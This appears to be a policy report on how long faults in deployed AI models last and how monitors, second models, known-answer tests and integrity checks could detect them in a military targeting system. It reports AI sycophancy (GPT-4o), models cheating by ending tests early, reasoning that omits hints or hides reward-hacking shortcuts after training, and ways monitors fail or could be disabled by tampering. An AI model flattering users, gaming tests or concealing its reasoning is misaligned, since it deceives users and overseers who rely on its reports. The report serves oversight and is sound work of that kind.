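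On 2 September, Anthropic reversed the change that caused the stray characters. On 4 September, it deployed a fix for the routing error and reversed the change behind the third fault on one model. After user reports indicated that another model was probably affected, it reversed the change there on 12 September. The routing fix had reached all of Anthropic's own services and Google's cloud by 16 September, but was still being rolled out to Amazon's cloud when the company published its account. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), lists it as resolved on 17 September.

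The routing error went undetected for more than three weeks, and finding and correcting its cause took about another week. It is unclear how long the error would have lasted if the change on 29 August hadn't made it 20 times as common. A military customer that receives a model through another company could wait longer for a correction, as Amazon's customers did.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

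Anthropic tests its models on standard sets of questions, and engineers try out changes with small groups of users first, but these checks failed to catch the faults. The company says Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so an error in the middle of an answer might not change the result. It also says the tests were too noisy to reveal small changes, and that it didn't run them continuously on the live service, where the routing error occurred.

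A test of 1,000 random questions on the live service in early August would have revealed little. By a rough calculation, about eight of the questions would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if Claude had failed all eight, its score would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. The score of a model that normally answers 80 percent correctly varies by about 1.3 points from one such test to the next, so nobody would have noticed the drop.

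Users' complaints were confusing because the faults affected people unevenly. Once the service had sent someone's message to the wrong server, it tended to send their later messages there too, so some people had problems for hours while others saw nothing wrong. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

The third fault was particularly hard to reproduce because the same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. A fault can therefore disappear during an inspection without the system detecting that it is being evaluated.

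Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Classification could have the same effect in a military system if the supplier's engineers aren't allowed to see the faulty recommendations.

### Claude Code in 2026

The same company had a similar problem the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

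- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code by default spent less effort on reasoning. Anthropic had decided this deliberately, to make it faster, and had told users.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a programming error made it discard its earlier reasoning. It was supposed to do this once, when a user returned after an hour's break, but then did so at every step. Claude carried on working but increasingly forgot why it had made its earlier choices.
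- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between actions to 25. This made its programming worse.

The second change had passed human and automated review, as well as several kinds of automated test. The fault it caused appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside Anthropic, made it harder to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public. A defence ministry that tests a system in a separate laboratory could miss faults in the same way if the laboratory version differs even slightly from the one in the field.

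The third change had passed weeks of testing. Engineers found it only when they removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Few users could have noticed so small a difference, but the engineers were already investigating complaints about the other two changes, and this one lasted only four days.

In both years the company credited users with helping to identify the faults. In 2026 it singled out those who had sent specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

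### Grok and ChatGPT

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in answers to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. xAI later said that someone had changed the bot's standing instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the behaviour lasted a few hours.

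Of the AI cases, this one comes closest to deliberate tampering. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the person responsible bypassed xAI's review of such changes. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). Gonzales reported for eWeek that xAI promised stricter reviews, public access to the instructions and round-the-clock monitoring.

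In July, a software update brought old instructions back into use, and Grok posted antisemitic comments. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI thanked X's "millions of users" for helping it act quickly. Grok's replies were public, so even people who had never used the bot could see and report them. If an intruder had told Grok to slightly understate one country's casualties, the answers would not have looked out of place to users.

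A less obvious fault at OpenAI lasted about five days. On 24 April 2025 the company began to release a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The release was complete on 25 April, and the company recognised the problem by 27 April. That night it changed the model's instructions as a stopgap, and the next day it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

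Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but it did well on the standard tests and users in a small trial liked it. No test measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results, a decision it later called wrong. One probable cause of the flattery was that OpenAI had begun to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. Approval ratings from officers could mislead the developers of a planning tool in the same way.

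ChatGPT had so many users that even a small minority who noticed the flattery could produce a clear signal. This may be why the result seems at odds with the experiment described earlier, in which most students didn't notice that a chatbot was flattering them. OpenAI also had the previous version for comparison. OpenAI had been discussing flattery in GPT-4o for some time before this update, which suggests that a milder form was already present and that restoring the old version would not have removed it.

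### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a Russian operation, is a test case for how long false information can persist in chatbots when no one controls both the source and the model. Since 2022 it has republished pro-Kremlin claims across many websites and languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect the operators want AI models to learn from the sites or find them in searches.

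NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published the best-known audit in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 percent of answers. This figure is not an estimate of what ordinary users see, because NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a way that assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to spread it.

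*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticised the audit for this and for not publishing its questions. In the paper's small test of four chatbots, only 5 percent of answers repeated false claims and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. These references appeared mainly when few reliable sources had covered the subject of the question, which the paper attributes to a gap in the available information rather than successful manipulation of the models.

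The explanations call for different remedies, but a lack of reliable sources would hardly reassure an intelligence analyst. Few reliable sources cover a small town near the front, and an enemy can deliberately fill that gap with false material. The laboratory experiments with poisoned datasets showed that agents often accept such material.

Neither audit measured how long chatbots kept repeating the claims. The network had been active for almost three years by the time of NewsGuard's test, but a single test can't show when a chatbot started or stopped repeating a claim. No company can end the problem by reversing one change, because the operators can open new sites after a developer blocks the ones it knows about, and other websites may already have copied the claims.

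### Which faults ended quickly

The table puts the faults with published timelines in order of duration, counting to the first full correction on the company's own service.

| Fault | What users could notice | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Political claims in unrelated answers | A few hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic public posts | 16 hours |
| Claude Code, word limit | Slightly worse programming | 4 days |
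| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Excessive flattery | About 5 days |
| Claude, stray characters | Foreign characters in a few answers | 8 days |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Forgetfulness after a break | 15 days |
| Claude, discarded words | Occasional poor answers | Up to 18 days |
| Claude, routing error | Worse answers for some users | 30 to 42 days |
| Claude Code, reduced effort | Less intelligent answers | 34 days |

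Conspicuous faults that many people saw ended soonest, and intermittent ones mostly lasted for weeks, but there were exceptions. Thai characters in an English answer are hard to overlook, yet they kept appearing for eight days because only a small subset of users got them. The word limit was subtle but ended in four days because engineers were already searching. The reduced effort lasted 34 days, although Anthropic had announced it, because the company at first considered it a good trade and took most of that time to decide it was a mistake.

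The list covers nine faults at three companies, which supplied most of the dates. Companies can publish timelines only for faults they have found, so the list probably leaves out the subtlest ones. A fault that degraded 0.8 percent of answers and never grew might still be active and undetected.

The number of users matters because each bad answer has only a small chance of leading to a complaint. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 does. A public service that gives a million answers a day, 0.8 percent of them bad, would receive 80 complaints a day. A targeting system that proposes 340 targets a day with the same fault rate would produce about three bad ones a day and one complaint every 37 days. Maven has many users, but they don't all see the same outputs, and they can't ask on social media whether others have seen similar suspicious targets.

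Military users should report problems at a much higher rate than the public, because many of them are specialists and a commander can order them to report anything odd. But Anthropic received complaints for weeks before it recognised a fault, even though nobody was trying to mislead it. An attacker could choose a fault that affects few outputs and resembles a problem the staff already know, as the attackers did at Natanz.

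## Tests of methods for monitoring a model in use

Researchers have tested several ways to monitor an AI system in use, mostly on civilian tasks such as exam questions, photographs and content filtering. The results are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how fast any of them would work in a war.

Suppose a system ranks 1,000 possible targets a day across 20 districts and judges whether many civilians are near each one. It normally gets 5 percent of these judgements wrong. Then a fault makes it overlook civilians in one district, which supplies 50 of the targets, and the error rate there rises to 45 percent. That adds 20 wrong judgements a day, each of which looks like a normal entry for a quiet area. The error rate across all districts rises only from 5 to 7 percent.

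### Later outcomes

The most direct method, which detection theory assumes, is for staff to mark each judgement right or wrong once they learn the truth and add the result to a running score such as CUSUM. After a strike, they learn the truth from battle damage assessment. For other targets, they have to rely on patrols, drones or people living nearby.

Some outputs are easier to check than others. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, notes that operators can check an identified tank against the sensor data, whereas a failed plan may still have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on spurious correlations. Whether civilians are present is a matter of fact, as with the tank, but judging whether a target was ranked correctly is more like judging a plan.

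If staff learn the truth about 1 percent of the targets, or 10 a day, a single score for the whole system takes about 71 days to raise the alarm, by the finer delay formula. A separate score for each district needs only about a dozen results from the affected district. One arrives every two days, so the alarm comes after three to four weeks, with no more false alarms in total. Damage assessment adds further time. Separate scores help only if staff group the results by the feature that the fault depends on. If the system overlooked civilians in one type of building across all 20 districts, scoring each district separately would not help.

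In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitored a small language model that answered exam questions, and gave the monitor one correct answer at each step. From step 200 they mixed in questions the model couldn't answer. The model's average error passed the permitted limit at step 280, but a monitor that relied on correct answers alone didn't raise the alarm until about step 530. At 10 results a day, that delay of about 250 steps would last about 25 days.

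Staff can detect a growing fault by tracking outcomes, and a constant one if they compare the error rate with a fixed limit. Like random audits, this method is slow to detect a fault that is rarely triggered.

### Known-answer tests

Staff can avoid the wait by mixing past targets, for which they already know whether civilians were present, into the day's real work. The delay then depends on how often they run the test and which cases they include.

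The choice of cases matters more than their number. If staff draw 200 cases in proportion to the system's work, about 10 come from the affected district. The fault raises the expected number of errors across the test from 10 to 14, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Among the 10 cases from the district, it raises the number from none or one to four or five. A constant fault shows up in the district's cases on the first run, and a growing fault does so once it is large enough. A triggered fault shows up only if at least one case contains the trigger, and even a good set of cases can give misleading results if the system recognizes that it is being tested.

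Test cases usually come with their own stored images and reports, so they check the model but not the data sources it uses today. If the district's population register now contains errors, the model will still pass.

A cheaper variant compares a model's answers with its own earlier answers. Before a language model writes each word fragment, it gives every possible fragment a probability. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitor that repeatedly sends a model a one-fragment prompt, asks for one fragment back and records these probabilities. In experiments, the monitor could detect a single step of fine-tuning. A probe this cheap could run all day on a live service, unlike Anthropic's tests in 2025. But at the initial rate of Anthropic's routing error, only about one probe in 125 would have reached a wrong server.

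This kind of probe detects changes in the model's answers, so it would give the same alarm for an improvement as for a fault. It can't detect a fault that was already present when staff recorded the first answers.

### A second model

A second model can judge every target on the list, so that staff need to look only at disagreements. It misses whatever both models get wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this with a standard formula:

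share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent. Suppose the second model has its own source of population data and gets 10 percent of judgements wrong, and that ρ is 0.26, as Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs from different model families. On a normal day, the two models disagree on about 5 of the district's 50 targets. Once the fault begins, they disagree on about 19. Staff could see that jump within a day or two without knowing the truth about any target. Comparing the district with the other 19 districts would also reveal a constant fault.

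If the second model reads the same false population register, it makes the same errors and the number of disagreements hardly changes, much as the databases agreed before the bombing in Belgrade. Even models that share no data source make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them, so using more accurate models may not solve the problem.

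Adding more models helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With k models and an average correlation r between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

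All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the models' error rates are high, but the correlation between their errors was similar on three other sets of questions.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families, as is usually advised, helps less than one would expect. They tested 15 models, reading each model's verdict from its internal signals as well as from its text. With one method of reading the signals, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Using a different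 type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model.

These results count against taking a vote, but less against using disagreement as a signal. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5 percent. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The vote discarded the answer of a lone correct model, but that answer would have been useful if a person had examined every question on which the models disagreed. Shared errors matter most when errors are counted by comparison with a second model's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks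 a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake.

Gorbett and colleagues add a check that needs neither correct answers nor a second opinion. Staff ask the system whether more than 50 civilians live near a target and, separately, whether 50 or fewer do. If it answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. If two models each answer yes to both, they share an error. In the researchers' tests, the check exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that two models both accepted in their text answers. In the remaining cases, the models were consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. A false register would probably produce such mistakes.

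### A separate human team

A human team that goes back to the original images and reports is slower than a second model but shares fewer of the system's errors. In Kohli's main experiment, the people's judgements amounted to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 for the models. The team has to work without seeing the system's judgement, because automation bias would otherwise make its agreement weaker evidence.

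How quickly the team finds the fault in the district depends on how it distributes its checks. If it reviews a steady 1 percent of targets, this takes three to four weeks, about as long as with the separate outcome scores. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, analyses a more flexible rule. Reviewers check occasionally until they find an error, then check every case until the score returns to zero, when they resume occasional checks. If the team applied this rule to each district separately, it would find its first error in the affected district after four or five days on average. It would then review every target there and usually have enough evidence for an alarm within hours. Ordinary errors across all the districts would add only about three reviews a day.

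Cao also proves that no rule based only on past results can avoid waiting for the next check. When the team checks 1 percent of cases, a fault that begins just after a check can go unexamined for the next 99 cases, about two days' work in the district. The flexible rule is of little use against a rare triggered fault, because the cases that follow the first error are normal and the team soon goes back to occasional checks.

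### Statistical monitors

Statistical monitors test for changes in a system's inputs or outputs without checking whether any single output is right. A common type stores the system's estimates from a period when it worked well and compares them with the latest 100. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each sample below that value, then takes the largest gap between the two shares, called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. In a single comparison of two samples of 100, a gap of more than about 19 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

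The affected district supplies only 5 percent of all estimates, so a monitor of the whole system would measure a gap of at most 5 points. With a monitor of that district alone, the gap could reach 40 points and would pass 19 points after about 50 targets, or a day's work. This type of monitor misses constant faults and rare triggered faults. It also misses growing faults if staff keep updating the old sample.

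Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this method on four models that screen requests for harmful content. In 800 runs with five kinds of change, the method detected 86.8 percent of the changes, after an average of 40 requests. This is close to the best case because the changes were large, with mostly harmful new requests compared against harmless stored ones. When ordinary traffic became more varied, false alarms increased 5.4-fold until Leong adjusted the monitor to the new traffic.

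Even a real change may be harmless. If civilians flee the district, a working system's estimates will fall just as a faulty one's would, and officers who expect an evacuation will probably explain the alarm away. An example from Cao shows that the size of a change does not indicate its effect. A model trained on Californian data predicted people's incomes in Washington, DC, and South Dakota. The data from the two places differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1 to 14.9 percent in Washington and rose to 27.8 percent in South Dakota.

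One way to reduce false alarms is to require a second sign of trouble. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm only if the model's confidence has also dropped. It correctly raised no alarm in 83 percent of harmless changes, up from 50 percent, while its detection of harmful changes fell only from 80 to 77 percent. In the district, this requirement could suppress a warranted alarm, because reading a false register would not in itself lower the model's confidence.

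Cao's remedy lets a change in the inputs start intensive checking but bases the alarm only on the results of those checks. If a harmful fault also changes the inputs, checking can start without waiting for the next scheduled check. In Cao's experiments, however, harmless changes led the monitor to request a check of almost every case. After a real evacuation, reviewers would have to examine all 50 of the district's targets each day until someone reset the monitor.

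Other recent methods try to get more use out of a small number of correct answers. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the monitor received one correct answer at each step, along with a second model's guesses at the answers to 15 more questions. It used the correct answer to estimate and remove the bias in the guesses. Adding the guesses moved the alarm from step 530 to about step 500. With the best second model, the alarm came at step 450, which cut the delay after the limit from 250 steps to 170. In a similar test on photographs, the alarm came about 160 steps after the limit, compared with 200 for correct answers alone. A monitor that used no correct answers never raised the alarm. The guesses save some time, but most of the evidence still comes from the few correct answers.

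### Logs and written reasoning

A log shows what a user asked, which records the software retrieved, what the model produced and who acted on it. Many models also write out their reasoning before the final output. Reviewers, or another model, can check both for conclusions that don't follow or sources that appear too often.

If a false population register caused the fault in the district, the model's logged reasoning may include the statement that the register lists few residents. One such statement would not look suspicious, but a reviewer who noticed that every low estimate in the district rested on the same register would have a likely cause to investigate as soon as another method raised an alarm. Logs may therefore save more time in finding the cause of a fault than in noticing it. They also have an advantage with triggered faults, because the trigger may appear in the record of a single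 case even when it has no effect on the averages. The delay in detecting a fault depends on how much of the logs someone reads, and a model can read all of them.

A monitor can catch more cheating when it reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. In a 2025 OpenAI study described in Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only the actions caught 60 percent of one kind of cheating, in which the model ended tests early so that it seemed to have passed. A monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95 percent.

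A model's stated reasoning is not a complete account of how it reached its answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints to questions and examined cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only a quarter of those cases, according to Naru News.

Training can make the reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The details are in Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and are quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. Words connected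 with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

If the 26 percent is a rise in the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Those the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it admitted fell from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only admissions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The run was small and produced no released model, and the shortcuts were ways of gaming a score, not false advice. Still, a military customer who relies on a model's written reasoning should ask the supplier whether training ever penalised that reasoning.

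Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal signals. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies such shortcuts, and small detectors that pick it up while the model works. These detectors could reveal shortcuts that the model's reasoning leaves out, but the customer needs access to the model's internals, and the signal may not appear when the model mistakes false data for true.

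### Integrity checks

Integrity checks show whether the model and its data are still the ones that staff approved. When staff accept a model, they run its file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, called a hash. They repeat this at intervals, and if even one parameter has changed, the hash no longer matches. They also verify the supplier's digital signature on updates, and record who supplied each data entry and when it last changed.

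This kind of check doesn't rely on bad outputs, so it can find a backdoor before anything triggers it. It detects an unauthorised change at the next check, whichever pattern the fault follows. But it reveals only unauthorised changes, so a fault in the approved version passes every time, as the SolarWinds backdoor did. Hashes are also unsuitable for a population register that clerks correct every day. Staff could instead look for unusual edits to the register, such as 300 changed entries in one district overnight.

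A customer who uses a model on the supplier's computers cannot inspect the model file and can check only the model's answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer in either of two ways. A tiny change in the model can shift those odds, so staff can look for changes by repeating the prompt and counting how often each beginning appears. This method worked about as well as the best methods that use the model's probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods. The researchers found suitable prompts for most of the services they tested.

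Suppliers change software and hardware for many innocent reasons, so an alarm should lead to a test rather than an immediate shutdown. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely in the Pentagon's AI office, recommends repeating a system's validation at intervals and after such events. In the district example, that would mean rerunning the known-answer cases on the day the fingerprint changed.

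### Which method would notice first

The answer depends on where the fault in the district came from. The table assumes that the fault begins suddenly, that staff analyse each district separately, and that the second model and the human team have a source of population data other than the register.

| Origin of the fault | First method to show it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the model's file | Integrity check | At the next check, before the first false output if staff check often |
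| An approved update contains the fault | Known-answer test with cases from the district | On the first run after the update |
| The population register becomes false | Second model | After a day or two |
| The fault was there from the start | Known-answer test, or second model if the register is at fault | On the first run, or a day or two after the second model starts work |

A statistical monitor of the district could respond to a false register as quickly as the second model, but staff would not know whether the civilians had really left. The second model's disagreements are stronger evidence of a false register, because they would not increase much if people had left and both models had data showing it. The human team would follow after about five days and could determine which model was right. Checking later outcomes would be slowest, taking three to four weeks plus the time for damage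 assessment, and the system would have made more than 400 additional wrong judgements by then.

If no other source of population data exists, the second model and the human team lose most of their advantage, and staff have to wait for outcomes or send someone to look. An independent source for the district, such as recent drone video or an aid agency's population estimate, would therefore do more than a better monitor to shorten the time the fault lasts.

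The order changes less for a growing fault than for a triggered one. If the error rate climbed to 45 percent over six months, the daily number of disagreements in the district would rise by one about every 13 days. Comparing the district with the others should reveal this rise within two months. If the system missed civilians only when a certain vehicle was parked nearby, and this happened once a day, a second model without the fault would probably disagree the first time. But it would also disagree with the system on about 105 other targets that day, so nobody would notice the fault unless someone examined every disagreement.

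### The cost of monitoring

If one review takes half an hour, examining all 106 daily disagreements would take 53 hours. That is the work of almost seven analysts on eight-hour shifts, or a third of a 20-person targeting cell. A 1 percent audit takes five hours a day, and the flexible rule adds about an hour and a half. Watching the rate of disagreement in each district and examining individual cases only when it rises would take much less time but miss most triggered faults. A compromise would be to examine every disagreement in which the second model reports many civilians and the first reports none, since these mistakes do the most harm.

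False alarms add up when an armed force uses several methods. If six monitors each give one false alarm every 100 days, the staff face one about every 17 days. If a real fault occurs once a year, they face more than 20 false alarms for each real fault, and officers may learn to ignore all alarms. Changing conditions make this worse. If false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent, as in Leong's test, each monitor would give one about every 19 days. A campaign that moves between regions changes the system's work at least as much as varied web traffic does. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that the recent methods that work without correct answers don't connect the alarm to any procedure for responding.

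A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. Leong used language models as monitors and limited the length of their responses, as an operator might do to save money. With a limit of 16 word fragments, three of the models reached the limit while still reasoning and returned no valid score for any of 100 inputs. The software recorded a default score each time, so a failed monitor could look like one that had found no problem. Staff should treat an empty answer as a fault in the monitor.

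Deliberate tampering is harder to rule out, especially if the monitor comes from the same supplier as the system, runs on the same computers or receives the same updates. One intrusion could then disable both. Using separate suppliers and administrators reduces this risk but raises the cost. Staff can also test the monitor by lowering the civilian estimates for one district in a copy of the day's results and running the monitor on that copy. If it doesn't flag the change, they can't treat a lack of alerts about the real system as reassurance.

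## What armed forces require and how a faulty system is withdrawn

After a monitor raises an alarm, the fault lasts until someone with the authority to do so suspends the system and the staff find another way to work. Published military rules cover this in detail for autonomous weapons, but only in general terms for decision-support software.

### American rules for weapons and for advice

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. When the first version appeared, the Federation of American Scientists noted that it aimed to make failures rarer and less harmful, and that it listed enemy cyber attacks among their causes. The 2023 version also requires new tests when a weapon's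 software changes.

Maven's recommendations fall outside these rules because a person decides on each strike. The directive's requirements cover a missile that picks one of ten vehicles by itself, but not software that proposes hundreds of vehicles to an officer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* would instead update the existing definitions. CSIS's broader definition would bring Maven under the directive, but it could also bring in every map and database that feeds it, and reviewers might then spend little time on each.

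The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles apply to all its AI, including decision support. One of them, governability, requires that users be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. It does not specify who makes that decision, on what evidence or how quickly.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed yearly after that. The deadline for the update was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

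### The 30-day target and the June memorandum

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry write that the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules unless a law requires them. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. If each supplier released four new models a year, a 30-day deadline would fall about every 11 days.

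The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains the order to update the directive. Assurance, one of its four pillars, requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's outcomes and correct them. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for naming no office to do this work and providing no money for it, but it does name the officials who had to draft a strategy for AI assurance and standard test methods by 3 October. The memorandum asks only for access to new models "without delay". Kane and Chaudhry write that it mandates their adoption within a month, but the 30-day target comes from the January strategy.

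The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, repairing and recovering from a loss of performance, whether through malfunction or attack. This definition covers every stage of fault duration. None of the published instructions uses the term, but the classified annex that the memorandum also called for may use it.

The memorandum also requires the government to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without official knowledge and approval. This should make it harder to slip in a backdoor through an update, as happened to SolarWinds' customers. But a supplier that discovers a backdoor in its own model must also warn the government and wait before withdrawing or repairing it, so the time to end the fault depends on how quickly an official answers. An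 emergency procedure agreed in advance could keep that wait to hours. The natural place for such a procedure would be the contract requirements that Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, expects to follow from the memorandum's four pillars.

### Who checks fielded systems

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how far the Pentagon had put its AI principles into practice. Pentagon officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. Of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026).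 The Pentagon counted completed tasks but had no measure of whether they made its AI more trustworthy, according to the same article.

The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Three respondents weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected cases can't show how common this is among the other 368. But respondents who don't know whether anyone will monitor a system probably also don't know who would receive an alarm.

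In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees trials under realistic conditions, to 46 people, about half its previous size. He said the change would save more than $300 million a year. The cut left fewer independent experts to question test results, though testing continued because the armed services run most of the trials themselves.

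In Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress, by contrast, required a team from across the Pentagon to assess and oversee AI models. The law set deadlines of June 2026 for creating the team and June 2027 for a common assessment framework. Under the 30-day target, a model released in December 2026 should enter service well before the framework is due.

### Britain, NATO and China

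Britain's main rule on dependable AI in defence is Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024. It applies to all military AI, not only weapons, so it lacks the gap in Directive 3000.09. It covers a system's whole life and requires the parts of the defence ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The Cove, an Australian Army website, sums up its standard as "appropriate human oversight".

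In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI. Its governability principle, like the American one, calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system. The alliance bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so the principle now applies to a system much like the American one. If a fault appeared in software the two versions share, NATO might not learn of it until the Americans or Palantir reported it. The principles are commitments and set no deadline for such a report.

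The Chinese military may well have internal rules on withdrawing faulty software that advises commanders, but none is publicly known. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China listed the features of the weapons it would ban, including that nobody could stop the device once it had started and that it could learn to exceed human expectations. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement covers software that advises a commander.

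### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is fit for a particular use in a particular setting. British defence standards have long required a version of this, the safety case, for equipment that could kill people. An assurance case starts with a claim, for example that a program's estimates of civilian presence are accurate enough for planning strikes in one region. That claim rests on narrower ones, such as that the program was accurate on past cases, that its population data are current, and that staff would notice if the program became less accurate or the data went out of date. Each narrower claim needs evidence, such as test results or a record of when someone last updated the data.

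The format makes it easier to see what a conclusion depends on. If the population register turns out to be false, staff can look up which claims relied on it and suspend only those uses.

A model that changes often weakens the evidence, because test results apply to the version tested. Suppose a defence ministry wants 95 percent confidence that a program makes a certain serious error in fewer than one case in 1,000. If it finds no such error in n randomly chosen tests, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly

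3 / n

so it needs about 3,000 tests without a single error. At half an hour each, experts would spend 1,500 hours checking the answers. When a new model arrives, they would have to start again, although they could reuse the questions and the correct answers.

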